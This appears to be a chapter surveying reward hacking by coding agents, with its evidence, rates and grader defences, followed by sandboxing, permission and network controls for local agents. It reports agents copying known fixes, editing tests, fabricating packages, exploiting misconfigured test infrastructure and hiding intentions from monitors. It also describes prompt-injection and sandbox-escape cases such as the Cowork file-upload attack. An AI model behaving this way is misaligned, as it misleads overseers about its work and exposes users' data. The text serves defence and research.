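OpenAI's *o1 system card*, a safety report from September 2024, describes an early public case. OpenAI was testing o1-preview, one of its first reasoning models, on exercises from hacking contests in which a model has to find a hidden piece of text by exploiting a flaw in a target program. In one attempt, a bug in OpenAI's test system kept the target from starting, so the exercise couldn't be solved as intended. A configuration mistake had also left part of the test environment's management software within the model's reach, and the model used it to get the text.

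OpenAI called the behaviour benign and similar to the troubleshooting it expects from models. It had not relied on the misconfigured barrier for security, and its wider infrastructure remained secure. But it also saw signs of "instrumental convergence and power seeking". Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps, such as gaining resources. The model had found its goal impossible, gained access to more of the system and used that access in an unexpected way. In its December report on the finished o1, OpenAI (2024) wrote that it had not seen this reward hacking again on its cybersecurity tasks.

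### Why reinforcement learning strengthens the habit

Many training systems compare several attempts at the same task. In *LEGO-RL*, attempt i with reward rᵢ receives a score, called its advantage, of

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (s + δ),

where r̄ is the average reward for the group, s is the standard deviation and δ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

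Suppose seven of eight attempts at the date bug are honest and fail, while the eighth copies the fix and passes. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. Copying gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each honest attempt gets about −0.38, so the model learns to copy and to avoid honest work. If all eight had failed, every advantage would be zero and the model would have learned nothing. On the hardest tasks, shortcuts may be the only attempts that pass and earn a reward.

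*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes a training run at Poolside, which builds coding models. Over one weekend, the model's score on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, jumped by 20% to about 64%, which would have put it at the top of the public ranking. Its scores on other benchmarks did not jump. The model had learned to look at later versions of the projects, which were still in the task images.

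*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, followed a model through training on three versions of SWE-bench. The test pass rate could keep rising while a growing share of passes relied on shortcuts. When the team counted those passes as failures, performance fell sharply late in training, as shortcuts began to replace the skill that the training was supposed to build.

Blocking one way around the grader may not stop agents from looking for others. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes agents that tried to reconnect the project to GitHub in later stages of training. OpenAI found that models reasoned increasingly about how they were graded during some reinforcement learning, and its 2026 training runs led models to probe the systems around them in more serious ways.

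*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and initial training. The model later trained mainly to imitate example answers cheated in 0.6% of cases, while the one later trained mainly by reinforcement learning cheated in 13.9%. Their later training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap.

### How often models cheat

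METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) that new models were changing tests and scoring code or finding existing answers. When METR asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a graphics processor, o3 instead returned the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated.

Later studies measured how often agents cheat, which depends heavily on the task. *EvilGenie* (2025) put contest problems in an environment where agents could easily edit the test files or write the expected answers into their programs. All the models cheated far more on ambiguous problems, though the set had only 9 of these and 145 clear ones. Thaman tested 13 models on longer jobs, such as cleaning data and searching logs. Cheating rates ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for the DeepSeek model. When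 the honest solution required more work but the shortcuts stayed the same, o3's rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% and Sonnet's from zero to 1.8%.

Reward hacking rates are much higher on tasks from public projects, because the answer is often online. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, June 2026) describes an audit by Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. A separate agent read the logs of 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. It judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved the known fix. Opus found the fix on the public web in 57% of all attempts and in the project's history in 9%.

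Jain then removed the history during the attempt and limited the network to servers that supply packages. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. Opus 4.8 would have dropped to about 32% if it had needed every fix it copied, so it could apparently solve most of those tasks itself. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that a leading model had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved, and that it still solved 237 of them after the team blocked GitHub. The drop in score therefore shows how much cheating inflated it, but understates how often the model cheated.

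In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested whether closing the network or telling agents to work only from the project they had been given was better at preventing shortcuts. They gave three open models 300 tasks in nine programming languages, three times each, in containers without later project history. Three language models judged each log by majority vote and agreed with human reviewers on 87.8% of attempted shortcuts. Each cell shows the share of attempts that included a shortcut, whether or not it worked, followed by the share that passed the tests.

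| Model | Usual prompt, network open | Usual prompt, network closed | Instruction, network open | Instruction, network closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.7% / 80.6% | 58.7% / 71.2% | 14.2% / 73.4% | 13.7% / 73.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 84.7% / 87.7% | 83.3% / 75.1% | 9.8% / 75.3% | 9.4% / 75.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 90.1% / 89.6% | 91.0% / 76.9% | 13.8% / 76.9% | 13.2% / 79.0% |

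Closing the network made shortcuts succeed less often, but the models tried them almost as often. The instruction reduced both attempts and successes, and the pass rates under it are probably closer to what the models can do unaided.

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) also found that models search for answers even when there are none to find. Gui ran nine models three times each on 20 tasks from three large projects, including Linux, with the network blocked, later history removed and the files read-only. Nearly every model looked for the answer, first in the project's history and then across the file system. Models searched on every task except two minor ones, correcting an email address and adding a file-type label. Gui plausibly attributes the searching to training environments that leaked answers, but did not train any models to test this.

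Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception, and Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem. Jain's audit of the same model contradicts this. The two set-ups differed in network access, effort setting and prompts, and Jain notes that cheating increased when the prompt told the agent to work without stopping. Finding no cheating in one environment is therefore weak evidence that a model won't cheat in another.

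It is also unclear whether stronger models cheat more. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes studies with conflicting results.

### LEGO-RL's defences

Researchers at Huawei and the Chinese University of Hong Kong published LEGO-RL in August 2026. It connects existing coding harnesses to reinforcement learning, and much of its design is meant to keep the reward accurate.

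Every attempt starts in a fresh sandbox, where the project's history is hidden and the agent cannot change the network rules. When the agent finishes, the system restores the history for tests that need it, undoes any edits to test files, and copies in the hidden tests for the first time. It then runs the tests with software already packaged in the image, so a change on an outside server cannot alter the result.

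The team measured several problems before adding these defences:

| Problem | How often | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the project's history | 4.6% to 20.5% | One version of the project until grading |
| The agent downloads the fix | 1.9% | Separate network rules for each stage |
| The agent edits the tests | 2.4% to 19.4% | Tests arrive at grading; edits undone |
| The grader applies the reference fix itself | 2.5% | Affected tasks removed |
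| The grader needs the internet | Not measured | Test software packaged in the image |
| The project does not build properly | Not measured | Reported as a set-up failure, not a zero |

The last three problems are faults in the environment. If the grader applies the reference fix, every attempt passes, whatever the agent does. A broken build makes good work fail. *LEGO-RL* therefore leaves out of the update any attempt that ends in an infrastructure failure. These attempts made up 2.4% to 7.1% of the total, depending on the harness.

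#### Timing

The team timed each stage across 3,699 training attempts with one harness:

| Stage | Average | Median | Slowest 1% took at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the sandbox | 21.6 s | 7.7 s | 275.2 s |
| Agent at work | 840.5 s | 708.4 s | 2,801.1 s |
| Grading | 35.9 s | 4.1 s | 928.5 s |
| Whole attempt | 920.4 s | 770.0 s | 3,189.1 s |

Sandbox preparation and grading together took about 6% of the average attempt's time, so a fresh sandbox and a separate grading stage add little time. *LEGO-RL* sets a separate time limit for each stage and starts new attempts without waiting for old ones to finish, so that the rare slow cases don't hold up the rest. With this approach, training completed seven steps in 7.5 hours, compared with three when the program waited. The two runs used processors of different speeds. After correcting for that, the team estimates 1.0 hour per step instead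 of 1.9.

Grading took a median of 3.81 seconds with the test software packaged and 2.72 seconds without packaging. The team kept the packaging only because it makes results repeatable.

#### Training results

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a 35-billion-parameter model, separately in three harnesses. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 64.0% to 70.4% in OpenHands, from 62.4% to 68.2% in Claude Code and from 57.2% to 66.6% in OpenCode. No task or project in the training set appeared in the benchmark. The model also seems to have learned to check its work. In OpenHands, it reread a file after editing it in 98.1% of attempts, up from 73.6% before training.

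These are the best scores from each run, and the OpenHands run ended slightly lower, at 68.6%. The team had the budget for only one full run per harness. It also did not train a comparison model without the defences, so the results show that a model can improve in this environment, but not how much of the improvement depends on protecting the grader.

### Separating the grader from the workspace

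The safest general design is to trust nothing in the agent's sandbox once the attempt ends. Like Amazon's service, Dan and colleagues grade the agent's patch in a fresh copy of the project, where they also restore the trusted tests. While the agent works, its sandbox can connect only to the model.

The original SWE-bench Pro grader ran in the sandbox that the agent had just used. It restored the test files but not the other software in the sandbox, so an agent could change the result without changing the project. Some agents did this when they could not download a package they needed. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and a model called Inkling each fabricated a package or its records outside their patches. Their work passed in the sandbox they had used but failed in a clean one.

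Restoring the tests also protects honest agents. In 44 runs, an agent had edited a data file that the hidden tests also needed to change. The old grader could not install its tests over the edited file, so it marked the run as failed even if the repair was correct.

Answers can remain in places less obvious than the project's history. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes agents that copied solutions from leftover build files and from a second copy of the source code. The team removed these, along with installed copies of the target project, and restored protected test files before scoring.

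Protecting the grader can reduce cheating without making tasks harder to solve. Thaman restricted file access, protected the files used for grading and checked intermediate steps more strictly. Across 13 models, the cheating rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success hardly changed, going from 83.2% to 82.8%.

Running the tests in a clean grader doesn't show how an agent arrived at its patch, so a patch copied from the official fix still passes. Dan and colleagues also acknowledge that a fake library inside the patch would survive the move to a fresh copy, so they inspect patches and logs for forgeries.

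*The Verification Horizon* adds a monitor that reads the log of each attempt during training and lowers the reward for suspicious behaviour. After each stretch of training, a separate agent checks a sample of new logs for new kinds of shortcut, and the team updates the monitor to catch those that recur. With the monitor, passes won through shortcuts fell from 28.57% of attempts to 0.56%, and passes without them rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The total pass rate fell from about 69% to 61%, so the model would have looked worse on test results alone.

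The same monitor supplied both the penalty and the measurement, so a model that had learned to avoid detection would have looked honest. Rogero cites evidence that models can learn to hide their intentions when training penalises what a monitor finds in their written reasoning.

#### Removing tasks that cannot be solved

An agent given an impossible task can only fail or take a shortcut. Dan and colleagues reviewed all 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro and had to repair or remove 480. In 141 of these, the tests required something the instructions never mentioned, such as an exact name. Where possible, an engineer rewrote the instructions, and a second engineer who had not seen the official fix then had to solve the task from the new text. Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% on the remaining 642 tasks, so many of the earlier failures were probably caused by faults in the benchmark.

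Training sets are too large for so much human work. *LEGO-RL* used automatic checks to reduce 36,884 candidate tasks to 21,681 that it could build and grade. It then kept the 2,699 that another model solved in one, two or three of four attempts. In an experiment with smaller sets, training on tasks in this range of difficulty improved the model, while training on an unscreened sample did not. Almost three-quarters of the unscreened tasks were never solved in the trial attempts.

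This filter discards difficult tasks along with impossible ones. *The Verification Horizon* found that tasks a model never solved were much more likely to be faulty, but some were sound. Removing every unsolved task would also remove the problems a stronger model could learn most from.

### When a shortcut is good engineering

Programmers read a project's history to learn why the code looks the way it does, and they search the web for similar problems. If the maintainers of the date converter had already published a fix, a customer would want the agent to find it. But in training, copying that fix teaches the model to search for answers instead of repairing code.

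Researchers disagree about what counts as a shortcut. Gui accepts ordinary browsing of the version history as honest, even if the model finds a later version, and also accepts a fix that the model remembers from its training. Ludwig and colleagues count code rebuilt from memory as a shortcut, which no sandbox can prevent. In one of Gui's tasks, which was to repair a faulty build, every model that inspected the installed packages was flagged, although Gui acknowledges that the repair required inspecting them.

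Adams and colleagues describe an agent that was working on a graphics problem and found a similar program on its author's website. They do not call this cheating, because relating a new problem to a solved one is an important engineering skill. They also had trouble blocking GitHub, because agents had good reasons to read other packages' source code there and some graders needed the site to install software.

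Clear instructions can establish what is allowed, but they don't always reduce cheating. They prevented most attempts in the tests by Ludwig and colleagues, and a similar sentence reduced cheating in Poolside's model without ending it. In METR's 2025 figures, which Rogero reprints, the cheating rate was 80% with the original prompt, still 80% when the prompt also asked the model not to cheat, and 95% when it asked for methods the designer had probably intended. According to Adams and colleagues, such instructions also let a developer fairly penalise an agent for cheating, because the prompt has defined what counts as cheating.

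## Coding agents on people's own computers

A developer using a coding agent on a laptop wants it to change the original files, whereas a training program can copy out the agent's patch and delete everything else in the sandbox. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Code and OpenAI released Codex, which reuses the name of OpenAI's 2021 model. In each, a harness on the developer's computer exchanges messages with a model in the cloud. Without added limits, Codex has its user's full permissions, as the OpenAI engineer Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*.

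### Asking permission for each action

At first, Claude Code protected the user's computer by asking for approval before it changed a file, ran a shell command or used the network. It could read files freely. Fixing the small bug in the date converter would have required five approvals, for the first test run, the package installation, each of the two edits and the final test run. Anthropic thought this was workable because the typical user was a developer, who could read a command and judge its risk.

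Within weeks, users were paying less attention to permission prompts, an effect known as approval fatigue. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of prompts, and that the more prompts they saw, the less carefully they considered each one. Someone who has just approved thirty harmless commands may easily miss a harmful one. The 93% figure doesn't prove carelessness on its own, because most of a coding agent's requests are harmless and should be approved, and Anthropic doesn't say how many approvals were mistakes.

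Even an attentive user sees only the command, not everything it will do. A developer who approves installing the date converter's missing package also lets the package's installer run. *Agenten-Sandbox* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German comparison of coding agents, gives the example of an installation script that nobody has read and that connects to an unfamiliar server.

Experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They watch the direction of the work and step in when it goes wrong. Anthropic doubts that this kind of supervision will keep working, because agents are writing more ambitious commands and people are starting to run several agents at once.

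Too many approval prompts can also lead people to give up the protection altogether. Before OpenAI built a Windows sandbox, Codex users on Windows had to either approve nearly every command, including ones that only read files, or let the agent run everything without restriction.

### Limits that the operating system enforces

With a sandbox, the user sets the limits once, and the operating system applies them to every command and any process it starts. The agent can then run the date converter's tests without asking, because a faulty test can damage only what the sandbox lets it change.

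On macOS, Claude Code and Codex both use Seatbelt, a framework built into the system. To run a command, Codex generates a profile, a set of rules for what the command may do, and starts the command under it. When the command tries to write a file, the kernel checks the profile as well as the user's ordinary permissions.

On Linux, both agents use bubblewrap, which builds on the same namespaces as containers but needs no image. Bubblewrap gives the command its own view of the file system, where the project folder is writable and most of the rest is read-only, so the command can use the compilers and libraries the developer has already installed. The command also runs in a separate network namespace, so it has no direct connection to the outside.

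Landlock, a feature of the Linux kernel, lets a program permanently give up access to chosen files and folders for itself and any process it starts. It complements seccomp, which cannot control access to individual files. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) describes an earlier version of Codex that used Landlock for files and seccomp to block network access. OpenAI has since moved the Linux sandbox to bubblewrap but still uses seccomp.

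All three tools restrict ordinary processes, so commands start quickly, but like containers they depend on the host's kernel.

#### What a command can read, write and contact

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes a typical policy. A command in the sandbox can read almost the whole computer. It can write to the project folder, a temporary folder and any other folders the user has added. It can contact only the outside servers that someone has allowed.

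In the date-converter repair, the tests run without a permission prompt. The package installer then tries to connect to a new server, so Claude Code pauses it, names the server and asks the developer whether to allow the connection. If the developer agrees, the installer can download the package into the project folder, but it still can't alter other projects. Connections pass through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards permitted traffic, so programs that ignore the proxy settings, including most database drivers, can't connect even to a permitted server.

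The rule for reading is the loosest of the three. It lets development tools read the files they need from many parts of the disk, but it also lets commands read saved keys and passwords. Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to block, so users have to name the ones they want to protect.

File and network limits depend on each other, so relaxing one can undo the other. A command that reads a key cannot send it anywhere without a network connection. But if the command can write anywhere on the disk, it might change a program that does have network access to send the key.

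Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. The agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules, so the reading tool may still be able to open a file that the sandbox blocks commands from reading. Local MCP servers, which are programs that connect an agent to other software, run with the user's full permissions. To isolate all of these together, the user has to run Claude Code itself inside a container, a virtual machine or a similar enclosure.

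Commands can also run outside the sandbox. Some tools, including Docker, don't work inside it, so users can list commands that should run outside. When another command fails, Claude can ask to retry it without the sandbox. If the user has already created a rule that allows the command, the retry runs without a prompt. Users and administrators can turn these retries off.

The sandbox is also off by default. Even when it is turned on, Claude Code runs commands without it if a required component is missing, unless the user has set this to be a fatal error. An administrator who wants dependable isolation therefore has to require the sandbox, make Claude Code stop when the sandbox cannot start, and forbid unsandboxed retries.

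### How Codex and other agents compare

Codex has separate settings for what a command can do and when the agent must ask for approval. For projects under version control, OpenAI's recommended settings in *Agent approvals & security* let Codex read and edit files and run commands in the project folder. With these settings, Codex asks before it changes anything outside the folder or uses the network. For folders without version control, which may have no history from which to undo a mistake, OpenAI recommends read-only access.

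Claude Code lets commands save changes to the project's Git history but protects the Git files that could make other programs run code. Codex makes the whole `.git` folder read-only, which is simpler and stricter but means that saving a change with Git requires permission to leave the sandbox.

Network access in Codex is off by default. If a user turns it on, commands can connect to any destination unless the user also turns on a proxy with a list of permitted ones. For its own staff, OpenAI allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. Codex also has an option, `--yolo` for short, that removes both the sandbox and the approval prompts. OpenAI recommends against using it.

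In October 2026 GitHub made a local sandbox generally available for its agent, Copilot. Cornelißen compared the defaults of four agents the next day:

| Agent | Sandbox on by default | Default network access from the sandbox | Windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | No | Depends on the settings | Windows 11 |
| Claude Code | No | No servers until someone allows them | Only through WSL2 |
| Codex | Yes | None | Yes |
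| Cursor | Yes, in the recommended mode | Common package servers | Only through WSL2 |

WSL2 is a Windows feature that runs a real Linux kernel, so Linux sandboxes work inside it.

### What happened to the prompts

Anthropic reports in *Beyond permission prompts*, which announced Claude Code's sandbox, that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. OpenAI also cites reducing approval fatigue as a reason to use Codex's sandbox.

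The 84% figure measures only interruptions. It does not measure how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped, or whether people considered the remaining prompts more carefully. Anthropic's employees may also work differently from other users.

Both companies now offer a model that can answer many of the remaining prompts for the user. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and risky) blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of "overeager" actions, which go beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic describes the classifier as one layer of protection inside a sandbox, not a replacement for one.

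Codex's version, auto-review, applies only to actions that already need approval, such as a request to leave the sandbox. A second agent checks them for data theft, credential searches, destructive behavior and lasting damage to security settings. If the review fails or takes too long, the action does not run.

### Building the sandbox on Windows

Windows had no ready equivalent of Seatbelt or bubblewrap. Wiesen describes three existing features that OpenAI considered and rejected.

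AppContainer isolates apps whose needs are known in advance, but a coding agent may use any shell, compiler or package manager. Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine with a fresh desktop, but Codex needs the developer's own files and tools. Home editions of Windows also don't include Windows Sandbox. Integrity levels stop less trusted programs from changing more trusted files. To use them, Codex would have had to mark the whole project folder as less trusted, which would have let every other program at that level write to it too.

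OpenAI's first prototype used an identity that belonged to no real person. The setup program gave this identity permission to write to the project folder. Codex then started each command with restrictions that made Windows allow a write only if both the user and at least one identity on a short list for the sandbox had permission. The date converter's tests could therefore write their results in the project folder but not in the developer's documents.

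The prototype's network protection was weaker. OpenAI wanted to avoid requiring administrator rights, which firewall rules need, so the prototype changed settings that network programs normally use and pointed them to an address where nothing answered. This stopped common tools from connecting, but any program that ignored the settings could still reach the internet. Wiesen calls this protection "advisory" and considered it too risky.

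The current version asks for administrator approval during setup and creates two extra Windows accounts. Commands that should stay offline run under one of these accounts, and Windows Firewall blocks its outgoing traffic even when a program ignores the network settings. Windows accounts normally can't read each other's personal folders, so the setup program has to grant the new accounts access to those folders. This can be slow, so it happens in the background.

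Copilot's network protection on Windows still depends on programs obeying proxy settings, according to Cornelißen. The same kind of weakness led OpenAI to abandon its prototype.

### Claude Cowork's virtual machine

Anthropic built Claude Cowork for general office work. Its typical user cannot be expected to tell whether a shell command that finds and deletes temporary files is safe. Anthropic wanted a boundary that did not depend on the user's judgement, so it put the first version of Cowork inside a full virtual machine on the user's computer. The virtual machine uses virtualization software that Apple and Microsoft supply with their operating systems.

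The virtual machine has its own Linux kernel, files and processes. The host shares only the user's chosen work folder and a `.claude` folder with it. The user's credentials stay in the host's keychain, the system's store for passwords and keys. For each session, the virtual machine receives a more limited token, which can be cancelled without cancelling the user's own access.

Cowork can share a folder read-only, with full read and write access, or with write access but no deletion. The last option would help prevent an accident like the loss of 48,000 files described earlier, though an agent could still overwrite a file with bad data. Cowork also has to find where a link leads before it checks the path, because a link inside the shared folder could otherwise give access to files elsewhere.

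#### Why the agent loop moved outside

At first, everything ran in the virtual machine, including the agent loop, the part of the harness that sends the model's commands to tools and returns the results. Nothing outside the machine could exempt a command from its limits. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to apply the limits to each command, so a successful prompt injection or a tired user's approval could let a command run without them.

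Cowork stopped working whenever its virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent loop to the host and kept code execution inside the virtual machine. Claude can now answer the user and help find the fault even when the virtual machine is down.

Anthropic judges that moving the agent loop out of the virtual machine has a minimal effect on security, because the virtual machine still limits the files and network that the agent's code can reach. But the loop is now part of the trusted computing base, so a flaw in it could affect the host directly. Before, an attacker would also have had to escape the virtual machine.

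Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine and onto the host. Inside the virtual machine, they were hard to audit, updates broke them, and some needed host programs such as databases. They now run like other software the user installs, so the virtual machine does not limit what they can do. Companies can choose which servers to allow.

*External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) applies the same division to existing agents. The agent (Claude Code, Codex or Pi) stays on the host, while every command it issues runs in a separate Linux sandbox that can access only chosen folders and servers. Three prototypes provide this sandbox using WebAssembly, Apple's containers or the QEMU virtual machine monitor. One aim was to make smaller, less capable models safer to use.

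#### Why security software could not see in

Many companies install endpoint detection software, which monitors the programs and files on employees' computers for signs of an attack. This software can detect that Cowork's virtual machine is running, but not what happens inside it. Claude Code's local sandbox runs the agent's commands as ordinary processes on the host, so the software can monitor them.

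Administrators can collect logs of Cowork's activity afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. A company may therefore have to choose between stronger isolation and a clearer view of the agent's work. The virtual machine also takes longer to start than a local sandbox, and it cannot stop data from leaving through a service that Cowork is allowed to use.

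### Files that other programs act on

An agent that can write only to the project folder can still cause damage outside it, because some programs outside the sandbox run files from that folder. File limits usually don't account for this. Git, for example, can run scripts called hooks whenever a developer saves a change to the project's history. If a prompt injection led an agent to alter a hook, the new code would run later with the developer's full permissions.

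In July 2026, The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* described how Pillar Security had escaped the sandboxes of several coding agents. In these escapes, trusted programs outside the sandbox acted on files written inside it.

The danger can also come from a project that someone else wrote. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported several flaws in Claude Code to Anthropic, three of which let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the most direct case, a developer downloaded a project to review a proposed change, and the project included a settings file that set Claude Code to run a command automatically. Claude Code read this file at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so an attacker's command could run first.

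All three flaws came from the order of Claude Code's start-up steps, so stronger limits on the agent's commands would not have helped. Anthropic fixed them by making Claude Code wait for the user's consent before it reads or runs a project's configuration. It now advises other developers to treat opening a project with the same suspicion as a request from the internet.

A user's consent at the start does not cover what an agent changes later, so Claude Code's sandbox blocks commands from writing to certain files, even inside the project folder. These include Claude Code's own settings, Git hooks, editor settings and the scripts that run when a shell starts. A user cannot exempt one of these files without turning off file isolation completely. Claude Code also ignores project settings that would turn off file isolation. Codex protects its own configuration folders and the whole `.git` folder.

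This protection can interfere with normal work. For instance, Git may fail to merge two versions of a project if it has to replace a protected file. The protection is also incomplete, because the agent must be able to edit source code, tests and build scripts. If a developer later runs the repaired date converter in an ordinary terminal, the agent's code runs without a sandbox.

### Separate tools for sandboxing any agent

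People can also run an agent inside a separate sandboxing tool instead of relying on the one its maker supplies. *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, 2026), from the company Kudelski Security, compares nono, Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox and OpenShell. The tools differ in how they isolate the agent, which connections they allow and how they handle secrets.

Nono and OpenShell restrict processes that run on the host's kernel. Nono uses Landlock and supports Windows only through WSL2, according to Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026). OpenShell, from the chip company NVIDIA, combines Landlock with seccomp. Docker Sandboxes and Microsandbox instead give the agent a virtual machine with its own kernel. According to Agentic Software Engineering's *Sandboxing technologies*, the start-up times of the library on which Microsandbox is built can be competitive with those of containers.

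NVIDIA says that OpenShell, by default, blocks every outgoing connection the user has not declared. A rule can name the program as well as the destination. An example rule in *Agent Sandbox Comparison Matrix* (Vaughan, 2026) lets the download tool curl read from one GitHub address but not send changes there. Administrators can update the network rules while an agent is working, but the file rules are fixed once the sandbox starts. Docker sends all of a sandbox's traffic through a proxy on the host.

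A separate kernel does not protect a password the user puts inside the sandbox. Nono therefore gives a tool a "phantom key" in place of the real secret, and limits what each tool call can do. Docker's proxy also keeps real credentials on the host, outside the sandbox. Claude Code can give commands a placeholder, which its proxy replaces with the real credential only in requests to permitted servers.

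In September 2026, TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5* reported a test of four sandboxes against six kinds of attack. The sandboxes were Claude Code's own, nono and two that TNG had developed. The test project was a fake app with a file full of keys. None of the sandboxes blocked every attack, but TNG found each one better than no sandbox.

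## Network access, credentials and outside services

Many agent tasks require packages, websites, databases and accounts on other people's machines, and each new permission increases the harm a mistake or attack can do. Suppose the developer of the date converter also wants the agent to handle customers' bug reports. The agent reads a report, looks up the customer's records in the company database, repairs the code and emails a reply. This job requires access to both the database and the email account, so one wrong decision can send a customer's records to a stranger, even if the agent's code never escapes its sandbox.

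### Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta

Anyone can file a bug report, so an attacker could submit one that describes a real fault and then tells the agent to attach every other customer's records to its reply. This is prompt injection, just as it is when the instructions are in a package's documentation.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) recalls coining the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, in which a program pastes a stranger's text into a database command and the database runs part of that text as code. Language models have a similar weakness because the developer's request and the bug report reach the model as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments it processes. No known method makes a model reliably obey one part and treat the rest only as information. Willison distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which users get a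 model to break its maker's rules.

The "lethal trifecta" is Willison's name for three conditions that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The bug-report agent meets all three. If it lost access to the customer database, an injected instruction could not make it reveal the records. If it could only draft replies for the developer to send, the records would leave the company only if the developer sent a draft without noticing them.

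Outward communication is the hardest of the three to remove, because almost any web request can send data out, including one that loads an image. A single tool can also provide all three. In 2025 researchers showed this with a GitHub connector that could read public bug reports, read private projects and publish proposed changes.

The trifecta describes data theft, so avoiding it does not prevent other damage. For example, an agent could follow an instruction to delete the customer database even if it cannot read secret data or send data out.

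Training makes models harder to fool. Anthropic reports that single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on one benchmark, and that 5% to 6% succeeded when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. At the 0.1% rate, an agent that read 10,000 hostile messages would obey about ten of them. Willison argues that a filter that stops 95% of attacks still fails by the standards of web security, because attackers can keep trying.

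An injection can also outlast the sandbox where it first appeared. If the agent copies the attacker's text into its saved notes or memory, it will load that text again in later sessions. Anthropic expects this problem to grow as agents keep more information between sessions.

### Controlling outgoing traffic

The surest way to stop data from leaving a sandbox is to give the sandbox no network connection. OpenAI's *Codex system card* says that an early version of its cloud coding agent had no internet access while the agent was in control. With this design, any packages the agent needs must be installed before it starts. According to PromptArmor's *Configuring Codex securely across every platform and use case*, Codex's cloud sandboxes by default have internet access while a start-up script installs packages, but not while the agent is running. If the script left out a package that the date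 converter needs, the agent could not download it after the tests failed.

An allowlist is more flexible. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* explains how users can permit chosen domains and HTTP methods, which label a web request as a download, an upload or something else. A user can limit the agent to methods that by convention only fetch information. This stops ordinary uploads, but a program can still put a stolen password in the address of a page it requests, and whoever runs the server can read it.

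Allowing a server also lets the agent use that server's functions. Developers often allow npm's public registry because JavaScript projects download packages from it. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist* notes that anyone with a free account can also publish packages there, so an agent hijacked by prompt injection could publish private data for an attacker to download. Allowing only HTTP methods that fetch data would block that upload.

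A package mirror is a server under the operator's control that holds copies of public packages. The sandbox can download from the mirror but has no connection to the public registry, so it can't publish anything there. The operator can also hold back new releases until someone has checked them, though agents then have to wait for updates. The mirror is also another component that can fail, as OpenAI's did in 2026.

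Most web traffic is encrypted, so an ordinary proxy can see which server a program contacts but not what the program sends. An inspecting proxy decrypts each request, checks it and opens a second encrypted connection to the server, so it can apply rules based on the method, page or account. Some programs won't connect through such a proxy because they accept only the original server's certificate. The proxy also handles every secret in the traffic, which makes it part of the trusted computing base. In *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, Smalley (2026) reported in October that a flaw in the network filter of Vercel Sandbox, a commercial product, could let data leave through an approved server.

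### An approved service and the wrong account

Claude Cowork, which runs the agent's code in a virtual machine on the user's computer, had an allowlist of servers the code could reach. The list had to include Anthropic's own servers because Cowork can't work without them. An outside report to Anthropic showed how an attacker could use this access to steal files.

The attack started with a file in the user's work folder that contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload the user's other files to that account. The proxy let the traffic through because the destination was an approved address.

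The virtual machine worked as intended, but the allowlist failed because it checked only the destination address. Many customers of a large service share the same address, and the credential in a request determines whose account the service uses. The allowlist could therefore confirm that a request was going to Anthropic's servers, but not whether it used the user's account or the attacker's. Anthropic now treats each allowlist entry as permission to use every function at that address, including file uploads.

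The repair is a new proxy inside the virtual machine that inspects requests to Anthropic and passes only those with the token issued to that machine for that session. It rejects a request with an attacker's key even if the destination is correct. Anthropic could not make this check on its own servers, because requests from Cowork look the same there as those from any other customer's program. The proxy also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere.

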